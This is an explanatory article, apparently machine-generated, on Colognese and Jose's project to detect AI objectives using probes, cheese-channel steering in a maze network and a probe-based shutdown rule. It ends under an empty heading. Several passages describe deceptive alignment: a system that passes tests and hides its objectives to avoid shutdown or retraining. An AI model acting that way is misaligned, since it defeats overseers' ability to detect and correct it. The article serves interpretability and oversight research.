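# Detecting objectives inside toy agents with probes: the Colognese and Jose project

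## The project, and what it means for an agent to have an objective

Objective detection is the attempt to work out what an AI system is pursuing by examining its internals, before the system has achieved it. It is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and is meant to help with AI safety, since detecting a harmful objective early would leave time to intervene. In late 2023, Paul Colognese and Arun Jose, researchers working on the idea, proposed trying it on agents small enough to analyse in detail. Their project, "Exploring toy models of agents", was one of the proposals for the ninth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams spend about three months on a research question under a lead who has planned the work.

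### The proposal

Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) is a list of project summaries that he wrote for applicants while leading another project at the same camp. He warned that the summaries were lossy and that most project leads had not yet reviewed them. According to his summary, the Colognese and Jose project aimed to help develop a theory of objectives, which might lead to methods for detecting them. Those methods might then help solve the inner alignment problem (explained below).

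The team planned to build a collection of toy agents, develop tools for probing them, use those tools to analyse the agents, and write up whatever it found interesting. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as an object's position, from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute for a given input. Pochinkov expected the project to look like an extension of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a study of a single trained network, to new models and environments. The leads wanted up to three people who knew Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch.

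Much interpretability research begins with small components of a network and builds upward. *High-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2023) proposed to start with theory instead, by defining what an objective is and then working out what one would look like inside a network. The hope was to find a list of necessary and sufficient properties. An overseer could then find objectives by scanning for a sufficient property, and rule out anything that lacked a necessary one.

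In September 2023 the list of properties was short. An objective must contain information about the target outcome, and the part of the agent that chooses actions must use that information. In a complex environment, an objective will probably also contain information about the current situation, in the form of abstractions such as the cheese's location rather than raw pixels. Colognese called these properties "rather weak". They do not distinguish an objective from other information that affects the choice of action, such as the agent's knowledge of where the walls are. Toy agents offered an easy way to test these properties and look for better ones. Jose had earlier tried to find the part of a network that corresponds to its objective. He described the attempt in *Trying to isolate objectives*, warning that he had not thought through much of his approach well enough.

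### Inner alignment, and why behaviour may not settle it

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective its designers intended rather than another that did equally well in training. The problem exists because training rewards a system for its actions. If two objectives produce the same actions on every training input, they lead to the same reward, and nothing in the process favours the intended one.

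One way this can go wrong is goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a network trained on computer-generated mazes and found that it kept moving towards the top right corner even when there was no goal there. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined more than 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and observed the agents in over 250 environments that differed from the training ones. They found that conspicuous features of the environment drove how the agents generalised. Goals learnt early could also persist and influence later ones, so the last task an agent trained on is, alone, a poor guide to what it will pursue.

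The right test environment can reveal goal misgeneralisation, but it may not reveal deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a different objective from the intended one, but behaves well during training because it understands something about its own situation, and good behaviour keeps its overseers from changing it or shutting it down. Colognese thinks overseers should choose inputs adversarially, to find cases where two objectives that agree on ordinary inputs lead to different behaviour. But a system that recognises the test can pass it. In the worst case, he argues, overseers should treat everything they learn from external behaviour as corrupted.

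Behaviour can also mislead in a more ordinary way, by making an agent that is heading for a different target look incompetent. *Introducing Project Telos* points out that an agent that fails to reach the expected goal may still hold a coherent internal representation of distance or direction relative to some other target.

### The overseer

Colognese's model of oversight has two parties, an agent and an overseer. The agent takes in observations and robustly selects actions that steer its environment towards some set of target states. The overseer, a person or system that watches the agent, knows the agent's architecture and its past and current observations and actions. It can also inspect the agent's weights and activations, and can shut the agent down or retrain it. To do its job, the overseer must detect a bad target before the agent reaches it.

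Colognese had earlier asked how much such an overseer could achieve if it could detect every objective a system has, evaluate whether the corresponding outcome would be bad, and shut the system down. He called an objective irreversibly bad if achieving it would cause a catastrophe or remove the overseer's power to intervene. An overseer that stops every system with an irreversibly bad objective therefore keeps its power to stop the next one, barring accidents such as losing the off-switch. To get a system that does useful things, the overseer must also either write good objectives into it directly or select for them through repeated training.

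Colognese himself pointed out weaknesses in the proposal. An objective may take a form so alien that nobody can translate it into an outcome, or the outcome may look good to the overseer but be bad. A capable deceptive system might also make its own objectives unreadable, so the overseer would have to detect the deceptive objective before the system could hide it. As a partial remedy for the evaluation problem, he suggested stopping the system whenever it adopts an objective that the overseer can detect but not judge. One reader objected that the proposal assumed the useful abilities instead of breaking them into smaller pieces. Colognese partly agreed and said he had meant it as a frame for more concrete work.

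### Objectives and target information

*High-level interpretability* defines an objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. This mechanism can be any process that chooses actions, whether it searches through options, follows rules of thumb or combines the two. In a chess engine, the objective is the evaluation function, which scores positions and directs the search towards good moves. In a simple thermostat, it is a stored temperature.

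A closely related notion is target information, which is information about the target outcome that the agent uses to tell actions that lead there from actions that do not. Colognese argues that every successful agent must have some. At each moment, only some of the agent's possible actions lead to the target, and which ones do depends on the circumstances, so a fixed routine will not work. An agent that picks correctly across many circumstances must be using information that distinguishes the good actions from the bad, and this distinction depends on the target. Since the agent needs this information to reach the target, it has it beforehand, which gives the overseer time to find it.

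The argument is sound, but it establishes only that the agent contains target information, not what form that information takes. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous table pairing every possible observation with an action. The table as a whole would contain target information, because someone who knew the environment could work out where the actions lead, but no entry or group of entries would stand for the target. Colognese does not claim otherwise. He expects target information in an arbitrary neural network to be extremely hard to detect and interpret, and he considered a demonstration that the task is too difficult to be an acceptable result of the agenda.

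No one yet knows whether real agents resemble the table. Another team at the same camp, led by Alex Altair, worked on this question. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* examines when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. A system that behaves like an agent without that structure may have no distinct component for an overseer to look for.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a more basic doubt. They examine attempts to find goals in behaviour and in internal states, and conclude that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, an agent's "objective" depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe it. This would be a problem for the attempt to list necessary and sufficient properties. It would do less damage to the practical aim, since an overseer who could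 predict from an agent's internals where the agent will end up would have most of what oversight requires, whether or not those internals count as an "objective".

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

The simplest agent to try these definitions on is a thermostat, which Colognese worked out on paper but did not build. It reads the room temperature T and turns on either a radiator or the air conditioning. Its target here is 20 degrees.

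The device is a neural network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(20 − T)

h₂ = ReLU(T − 20)

Each hidden unit passes its value unchanged to one output. The first output stands for the radiator and the second for the air conditioning. The agent turns on the device with the larger output, or the radiator if the two are equal. At 17 degrees the outputs are 3 and 0, so the radiator comes on. At 23 degrees they are 0 and 3, so the air conditioning comes on. At exactly 20 degrees both are 0, so the radiator comes on.

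The target is easy to find in this network. The first hidden unit multiplies T by −1 and adds 20, and the second multiplies T by 1 and adds −20. These added constants, called biases, are the target temperature with a plus or minus sign. Changing them changes the temperature at which the room settles. But a few edits show that the stored number and the target don't match as closely as they seem to.

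| Edit to the network | Biases | Temperature at which it switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and −20 | 20 |
| Change both biases | 22 and −22 | 22 |
| Raise only the first bias | 22 and −20 | 21 |
| Lower only the first bias | 18 and −20 | 20 |
| Subtract 2 from the reading before it enters | 20 and −20 | 22 |
| Multiply the hidden units' input weights and biases by 5, divide their output weights by 5 | 100 and −100 | 20 |

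Changing both biases cleanly changes what the device pursues, without retraining. Changing only one gives odder results. With biases of 22 and −20, both hidden units are active between 20 and 22 degrees, and the device switches action at 21. With 18 and −20, both units are inactive between 18 and 20 degrees, and because ties go to the radiator, the device behaves as it did before the change. An overseer who read only the first bias would be wrong about the device's target in both cases.

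Subtracting 2 from the temperature reading retargets the thermostat without changing any of the network's weights. The network still switches when its input reaches 20, but by then the room is at 22. Colognese treats the input as the thermostat's crude world model, a single variable that tracks the temperature, and notes that any agent that maps a world model to actions can be retargeted this way. This complicates the overseer's job, because the biases still correspond to a target of 20 whatever the sensor is doing. The device's objective also depends on its wiring. If an electrician swapped the cables of the radiator and the air conditioner, every number in the network would stay the same, but the device would drive the room away from 20 degrees.

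Colognese draws his own lesson from the last row of the table. Multiplying the numbers going into the hidden layer by α and the numbers coming out by 1/α leaves the thermostat's behaviour unchanged, but can make the biases almost any size. He allows any non-zero α, but the outputs themselves stay the same only if α is positive, because ReLU(αx) equals α·ReLU(x) only then. With α = −1, the outputs at 17 degrees change from 3 and 0 to 0 and −3. The thermostat still picks the radiator, but only because its two hidden units mirror each other, which keeps the difference between the outputs at 20 − T. A ReLU network without that symmetry would generally behave differently after a negative rescaling.

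After the rescaling, the negative of each hidden unit's bias divided by its input weight is still 20. The target can therefore be recovered from this ratio, but only by someone who already knows which numbers to compare. Colognese concluded that target information is better thought of as residing in the function from the agent's world model to its outputs than in any one stored value. He also considered a thermostat that receives its target through a second input, such as a dial on the wall. Its target would be an activation rather than a weight, and an overseer could watch it change as someone turned the dial. *High-level interpretability* predicts that this kind of information, which depends on the situation, will be easier to detect.

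### What came of the project

The camp ran from mid-January to mid-April 2024. Linsefors, one of the two staff members who ran it, reported 159 participants, the most of any camp so far. The toy-agents team had four members: Colognese, Jose, Ben Sturgeon and Narmeen Oozeer. The camp's records list a blog post as the planned output but don't link to one. They include only advice to subscribe to Colognese's posts on the forum LessWrong for news of the results. The posts he had published there by May 2024 did not include these results. By then he had written two posts on detecting hidden cognition, which roughly means reasoning inside a model that its outputs do not reveal.

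The closest thing to a published result is a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. Its summary, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, thanks Colognese and Oozeer for collaboration on "an early version of this work". The summary does not mention the camp, but it is reasonable to infer a connection because the thesis extends the maze-network study to a new environment, as planned in the proposal, and *High-level interpretability* had suggested that environment.

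That environment is Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. In the thesis, the agent was an image-processing network with five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, trained for about 800 million steps until it played the game almost perfectly. When the locks were then removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in a cross-shaped maze with one object at the end of each arm, it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

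Linear probes on the third convolutional layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy, while probes on the final layer reached about 20 per cent, which is chance. The 99.3 per cent result is weaker than it sounds because the keys always come in the same order. A probe can therefore identify the target from which keys are left in the maze, whether or not the network uses that information to choose its actions.

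The interventions are better evidence. A convolutional layer produces several parallel grids of activations, called channels. In this network, the same channels responded to every object, but their average activation differed from object to object. Adding a constant offset to every activation in one layer could therefore redirect the agent. In the fourth convolutional layer, an offset of +4.8 sent it to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. However, it was hard to predict which target an offset would produce, and the offsets may work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

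A second experiment stayed closer to normal operation. Strongly negative activations marked the regions where the agent still had to go, and faded towards zero as it collected each object. Setting them to zero in chosen regions kept the agent out of those regions in every trial, although no wall stood in the way. This held even after the objects had changed places, so the edit acted on locations rather than kinds of object. In this network, then, a map of the places the agent still has to visit helps steer it, which is quite different from a stored target like the thermostat's 20.

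These results come from one game and one compressed network, and mostly from a single snapshot of its training. The pattern of negative activations persisted across other snapshots, but the details of individual channels changed. The results also differ from what researchers had found in the original maze network, where the agent had only one thing to look for and the network had channels that tracked it.

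## A trained maze-solving network and its cheese channels

The network that Colognese and Jose wanted to extend plays Maze, one of the games in Procgen, a suite that OpenAI designed to study how well agents generalise. A mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a randomly generated maze and has to reach a piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares. At every step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

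The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each channel in these layers roughly preserves the layout of the maze image, so activations at the top left respond mainly to what is at the top left of the maze. A researcher can therefore lay a channel's activations over the maze and compare the two by eye.

### Moving the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse by rewarding it only for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, which makes this an example of goal misgeneralisation.

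To tell this failure from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function R, weighted by its prior probability η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η(R)

The other, p_dev(τ), is a similar mixture of "devices", policies that pursue no objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. The team computed these quantities only for a simple gridworld. In the maze, they hypothesised that the mouse's objective was to reach the corner, which fitted its behaviour, but they acknowledged that other objectives might fit it too.

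They also trained a series of networks with the cheese placed at random in a region of n×n squares in the top right. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Their results were more encouraging in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent had learnt to run to the right instead of fetching a coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

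### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of the n = 5 network from this series. Alex Turner supervised the work, and the team had published its first results earlier that year in a forum post with the same title.

This mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and in some mazes it reaches neither. To find out what makes the difference, the team looked for mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part. They left out mazes with the cheese in its old training region, which gave them 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely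 to reach the cheese if it lay

- far from the top right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square, or
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

The distance to the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. In one maze the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not detour two squares for cheese further from the corner.

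The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is more surprising. Walls make this distance irrelevant to the length of the walk, so an agent trying only to reach its reward quickly would ignore it. But the evidence for this effect is weaker. Dropping this distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and when the team repeated the analysis on 13 networks with different training regions, the effect vanished in three and changed sign in one. The effects of the other two distances had the same sign in all 13. The forum post had included a fourth factor, the decision square's distance from the corner, with an effect opposite to the one the team expected. A reader warned that correlated factors can produce misleading signs, and the team later dropped this fourth factor as a probable statistical artefact.

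Mini and colleagues take the regression as evidence that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The regression alone doesn't establish this, because a single fixed rule, such as "head for the corner, with a bonus for cheese close by", would also make the mouse's choices predictable. The case for separate goals depends more on what happened when the team edited the network.

### Subtracting the cheese

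The team's first edit was a subtraction. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese in the picture and once without. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the two sets of activations at a layer about halfway through the network:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

If the layer had only two units, and their activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries. The team subtracted it from the layer's activations at every step of the mouse's walk.

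On the starting square, this subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, and the same subtraction might not do anything sensible. But across 100 mazes, it substantially reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent instead, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

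Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that the vector may control whether the network registers cheese at a particular place, so strengthening the signal has no further effect once the network registers it. If so, a vector computed in one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in a similar position, and the team found that it worked when the two positions were within about two squares of each other. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few mazes the behaviour differed, so the explanation is incomplete.

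If Grietzer is right, the edit works much like the offset to the thermostat's temperature reading. It changes where the agent ends up by changing what the agent perceives, and does not show how the network weighs cheese against the corner.

Turner also made a "top-right vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with a path opened to the extreme top right and subtracting its activations for the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. When the team added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, they got both effects. This is some evidence that the network handles attraction to the corner and attraction to the cheese at least partly separately.

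### Eleven channels

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less inclined to seek cheese, with no other visible change.

The layer is the output of the first residual block (a group of layers whose input is added back to its output) in the second of the network's larger "IMPALA" blocks. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The team moved the cheese and watched the grids, and found 11 channels whose activations moved with it.

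A channel that tracks the cheese may not influence the mouse, and it may also carry other information. Mini and colleagues tested both possibilities by replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels influence the mouse and carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent when it was not.

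The contrast was weaker when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner said he would have expected a larger difference if the channels carried only the cheese's position. An average over all squares may hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. Still, the 11 per cent figure suggests that the channels carry other information that affects behaviour.

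### Steering with one number

In one experiment, the team changed a single activation out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the direct path there. For a path of t steps, with action aᵢ leading onwards from position sᵢ, their score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

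P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These scores are averages per step, not success rates. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the end after some wrong steps.

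The edits controlled the mouse least well when the target square was away from the route between the starting square and the top right corner. In the comments on the forum post, Turner guessed that in the largest mazes the edits would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time, but he had not run the statistics. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also use the cheese's position in ways the team did not find.

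Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because 11 channels track the same thing, and distributed because no single channel accounts for the whole effect. They are retargetable because changing them can send the mouse somewhere else without retraining the network.

### Is the cheese's position an objective?

One reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, and that any motivation must break down into simple operations like this one. Grietzer added that the channels seemed to feed into different computations, each making the mouse more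 likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader still doubted that editing beliefs would give control over a more capable agent, whose plans might depend on those beliefs in complicated ways. Turner agreed and said that such control was not his main interest.

In Colognese's terms, the cheese's position is target information when the mouse is heading for the cheese, because the mouse uses it to choose between paths. But the channels also encode the cheese's position when the mouse goes on to ignore it. An overseer who read the channels and predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese would have been wrong in more than a quarter of the team's decision-square mazes. To do better, the overseer would need to know how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, which the channels don't show.

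Going to the corner also doesn't quite fit the usual description of inner misalignment. A mouse that only went to the corner would earn full reward if the cheese were always on the same square, but it would often miss cheese that could be anywhere in a 5×5 region. A commenter on the forum post used this point to argue that the network had learnt several goals, active in different situations, and that some of them would not maximise reward if pursued alone. An overseer who searched the network only for objectives that fit the training rewards perfectly could therefore miss one that matters.

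### Later work on maze agents

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, well after the cheese channels. Many channels there correspond to moving up, down, left or right. They point towards the cheese when it is in its old training region, but often towards the corner when it is elsewhere. The project suggests that some components push towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and the stronger total determines the move. This layer is a more useful place for an overseer to look, although the network's next move is nearly determined by that point.

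Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a network from the Langosco experiments and found channels for walls and paths in the first layer. In a slightly later layer, some channels responded near the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. This is compatible with the earlier team's finding of cheese channels deeper in the network. Trim and Grayston also tested whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. With the mouse already in the corner, the network assigned a probability of less than 10 per cent to moving left, towards the cheese, and about 51 per cent to moving down. This result counts against the idea, but it comes from only one maze.

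Other researchers have reused the corner experiment to test remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) kept the original game, with training regions of size 1 to 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the game with fixed-size mazes whose walls are randomly placed blocks. These mazes can have more than one shortest path between two squares, so the path score above would need adapting.

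Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggested that colour mattered more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this in a simpler 5×5 maze. But Brown and Young trained agents on 12 combinations of shape and colour and found that shape usually mattered more. The preference for colour may therefore be specific to the objects or networks in the original experiment.

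Brown and Young also tested whether their agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects were consistent. They gave each object a score, with the probability of choosing one object over another depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7 per cent of the rest, although training had not required a consistent ranking. However, each comparison pooled 100 episodes, so an agent could have a stable ranking overall and still choose differently from maze to maze, depending on where the objects were.

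## Probing the maze network for its target

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and inspecting the activation grids by eye. In September 2023, Colognese and Jose tried using probes for the same task, since an overseer could in principle run them on every layer and for any object. *High-level interpretability* describes the work as initial exploration rather than rigorous analysis. Colognese and Jose published the scores as graphs and drew conclusions only about which curves were higher, not by how much.

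### Jose's earlier attempt

Jose first looked for the objective in a network's weights. In *Trying to isolate objectives*, he describes training a model on one reward long enough for it to learn its environment well, then training it on a different reward. He hoped the second round would mainly change the model's objective, so that he could locate the objective from the change in the weights.

That would require the model to work out its behaviour afresh from its knowledge and its objective. Jose came to think this unlikely, since training also changes the model's habits directly. He then tried reversing the change. If M_A and M_B are the weights before and after the second round, the new model is

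M* = M_A − (M_B − M_A)

He thought M* might tend to minimise the second reward. The subtraction also damaged the model's general competence, so he retrained it briefly on the first reward, but the retrained model showed no such tendency.

Jose concluded that he had been wrong to assume that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in the objective. For example, retraining the thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees would add 2 to one bias and subtract 2 from the other. Applying the opposite changes to the original thermostat would lower its target to 18 degrees, not make it avoid 22.

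He suggested training copies of a model on many different rewards and averaging the resulting changes, so that the irrelevant changes might cancel out. But he thought he should have started by asking what an objective inside a network would look like. A small network might contain only rules of thumb, with no separate objective, or it might contain a pointer to something in its environment.

### Two kinds of probe

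The probes came from Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the team that studied the cheese channels. Both kinds are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

A full-image probe takes all the activations in one or more channels as a single long list and predicts a coordinate, such as the mouse's horizontal position. Its score is the share of the variance that it explains:

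R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true coordinate, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average coordinate. Suppose the cheese is in columns 2, 4 and 6 of three mazes. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 score 0.75, and always guessing the average, 4, scores 0. Predictions of 6, 4 and 2 score −3, because a probe that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score.

At each square of the layer's grid, a convolutional probe reads one activation from each channel and predicts whether the object is there, using the same weights at every square. Its score is its accuracy, and the baseline of 0.5 implies that squares with and without the object counted equally. Otherwise, on a 16×16 grid, a probe that always predicted "no cheese" would be right on 255 of the 256 squares.

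The two kinds of probe also differ in how many training examples they get for each weight. Colognese and Jose typically used 1,500 mazes. In the layer with the cheese channels, a full-image probe that reads every channel has 32,768 weights and gets one example per maze, while a convolutional probe has 128 weights and gets 256 examples per maze. The full-image probe could therefore easily fit its training mazes perfectly and still fail on new ones.

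A convolutional probe can find information about the cheese only at the cheese's own square. If a later layer has converted the cheese's location into a direction to move, such as left, the information is no longer there. Colognese and Jose suggested that full-image probes might do better in such layers, but they had not spent much time on the full-image results.

### Cheese scores in three networks

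Colognese and Jose used two of the 15 networks in the Langosco series, which differ in n, the width of the cheese's training region. Their "cheese model" is the n = 15 network, which reaches the cheese fairly consistently wherever the cheese is. Their "top-right model" is the n = 1 network, which goes to the top-right corner and ignores the cheese. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels and ran their main experiments in a different network, n = 5, which has the same architecture. The n = 5 mouse would have been a harder test, because it goes to the cheese only some of the time, so its objective is unclear from its behaviour.

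The first experiment compared these two networks with an untrained one with the same architecture but random weights. Colognese and Jose had no way to locate the action-selection mechanism, so they assumed it was in the middle or later layers, since the early ones were more likely to be processing the picture. They predicted that probes of the later layers would find the cheese's position more easily in the cheese model than in the other two, which don't need it.

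The results matched the prediction in both the middle and later layers. But the convolutional probes also scored above 0.5 on the untrained network. Convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of the picture even with random weights, and the network's residual connections carry earlier activations forward. An overseer can't conclude from a score above the baseline that a network is using the cheese's position, or even that training taught it to notice cheese. Comparing the three networks is more informative because they share the same architecture.

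### Cheese, mouse and gem

The second experiment used only mazes with both a cheese and a red gem, placed at random. Colognese and Jose predicted that probes on the cheese model's middle and later layers would score high for the positions of the cheese and the mouse, since the network needs both to choose a path. They predicted low scores for the gem's position.

This also turned out as predicted. However, the gem was harder than the cheese for probes to find even in the raw picture, so its low scores in later layers might just reflect how it looks. Colognese and Jose pointed out that the mouse seemed even harder to find in the raw picture, yet probes found it easily in the later layers. They also noted that the gem scores in the cheese model were about the same as in the untrained network, which suggests that training had not taught the cheese model to track the gem.

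The gem scores may also be low because the cheese model had trained in mazes where cheese was the only object, so it had no reason to learn to recognise gems. The more worrying case is an agent that recognises several objects and pursues one of them. Such an agent might track the gem closely to avoid it, or because the gem sometimes blocks the way. The high scores for the mouse show that a network can track something important to its choices without pursuing it.

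### A rule for shutting the network down

Colognese and Jose then turned the second experiment into a simple detection method. The overseer

1. lets the network take one action in a maze, records the picture and the activations, and repeats this in 1,500 mazes,
2. trains probes to predict the positions of the cheese, the gem and the mouse, and
3. shuts the network down if the gem scores higher than the cheese.

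Colognese and Jose imagined applying the same procedure to a future AI system, with "human flourishing" replacing the cheese and something terrible replacing the gem. On the cheese model, the cheese scored higher, so the overseer would correctly let the network run.

This was a single success on a network whose behaviour the researchers already knew, and it used scores from the experiment that inspired the rule. They also reported that the method worked to some extent with a yellow star instead of the gem. A natural next test would be a network trained to pursue the gem, which the overseer should shut down. Colognese and Jose did not expect the rule to work on advanced agents, and planned to try better methods in auditing games, where investigators search for an objective that someone else has planted.

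The rule only works if the overseer already knows the candidate targets. It also cannot distinguish an agent that pursues something from one that avoids it, since both need information about its location. Colognese and Jose acknowledged this and thought it might be very difficult to solve without either a detailed understanding of how the agent selects actions or observations of its behaviour.

The rule also cannot detect the objective of the top-right model. Colognese and Jose probed for the position of the top right corner and found that all the models tracked it, probably because the corner's position in the picture depends only on the size of the maze. Any network that preserves the maze's outline therefore preserves the corner too. They weren't sure how the top-right model represents the corner, or whether it does. The rule could easily give the wrong answer for this network. Cheese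 is easier to find than the gem in the raw picture, so it might score higher even though the network pursues neither, and the overseer would then let the network run.

### What a probe score measures

Colognese and Jose originally treated probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a comment, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose objected that this was wrong because of the data processing inequality:

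I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the picture of the maze, t(X) is a layer's activations, and Y is the position of the cheese. The inequality means that the activations cannot contain more information about the cheese than the picture they come from. If probe scores measured mutual information, no layer could score higher than the raw picture. But the mouse was hard to find in the raw picture and easy in later layers. Colognese accepted the objection and added it to the post, writing that he was still thinking about which notion to use instead.

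Belrose's own suggestion was that probes measure a kind of "usable" information. Consider two random bits, a and b, and their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A linear probe that reads a and b answers "1" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. To get all four cases right, it needs

- w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, for the cases where the bits differ, and
- c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, for the cases where they are the same.

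Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so the probe gets at most three cases right. If a network has a unit that computes XOR, a probe on that unit gets all four right. The unit carries one bit of information about the answer, the same amount as the two original bits together, but in a form that is easier for the probe to read.

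Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They define the information that X provides about Y relative to a class V of predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V is restricted, computation on X can increase this difference. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power, but almost none for an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it.

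In the XOR example, let V be the set of predictors that logistic regression can produce. The best predictor in V that reads a and b gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero bits, compared with one bit when the predictor reads the XOR unit. For linear regression, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. A full-image probe's score measures something close to this, although usable information is defined by the best possible linear predictor and is therefore never negative.

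Belrose's objection changes the interpretation of the experiments more than their results. The cheese model takes information about the cheese that was already in its input and puts it in a form that a linear probe can read. Like the probe, each layer of the network starts by taking weighted sums, so the network can easily use information in this form, which is some reason to think it does. A low score is harder to interpret, because the gem's position might be present in a form that the rest of the network can read but the probe can't.

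*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a thesis on the Heist game, reports that a linear probe on the whole first layer identified the agent's current target only 20 per cent of the time. However, several individual channels in that layer detected particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy.

### Readable information and used information

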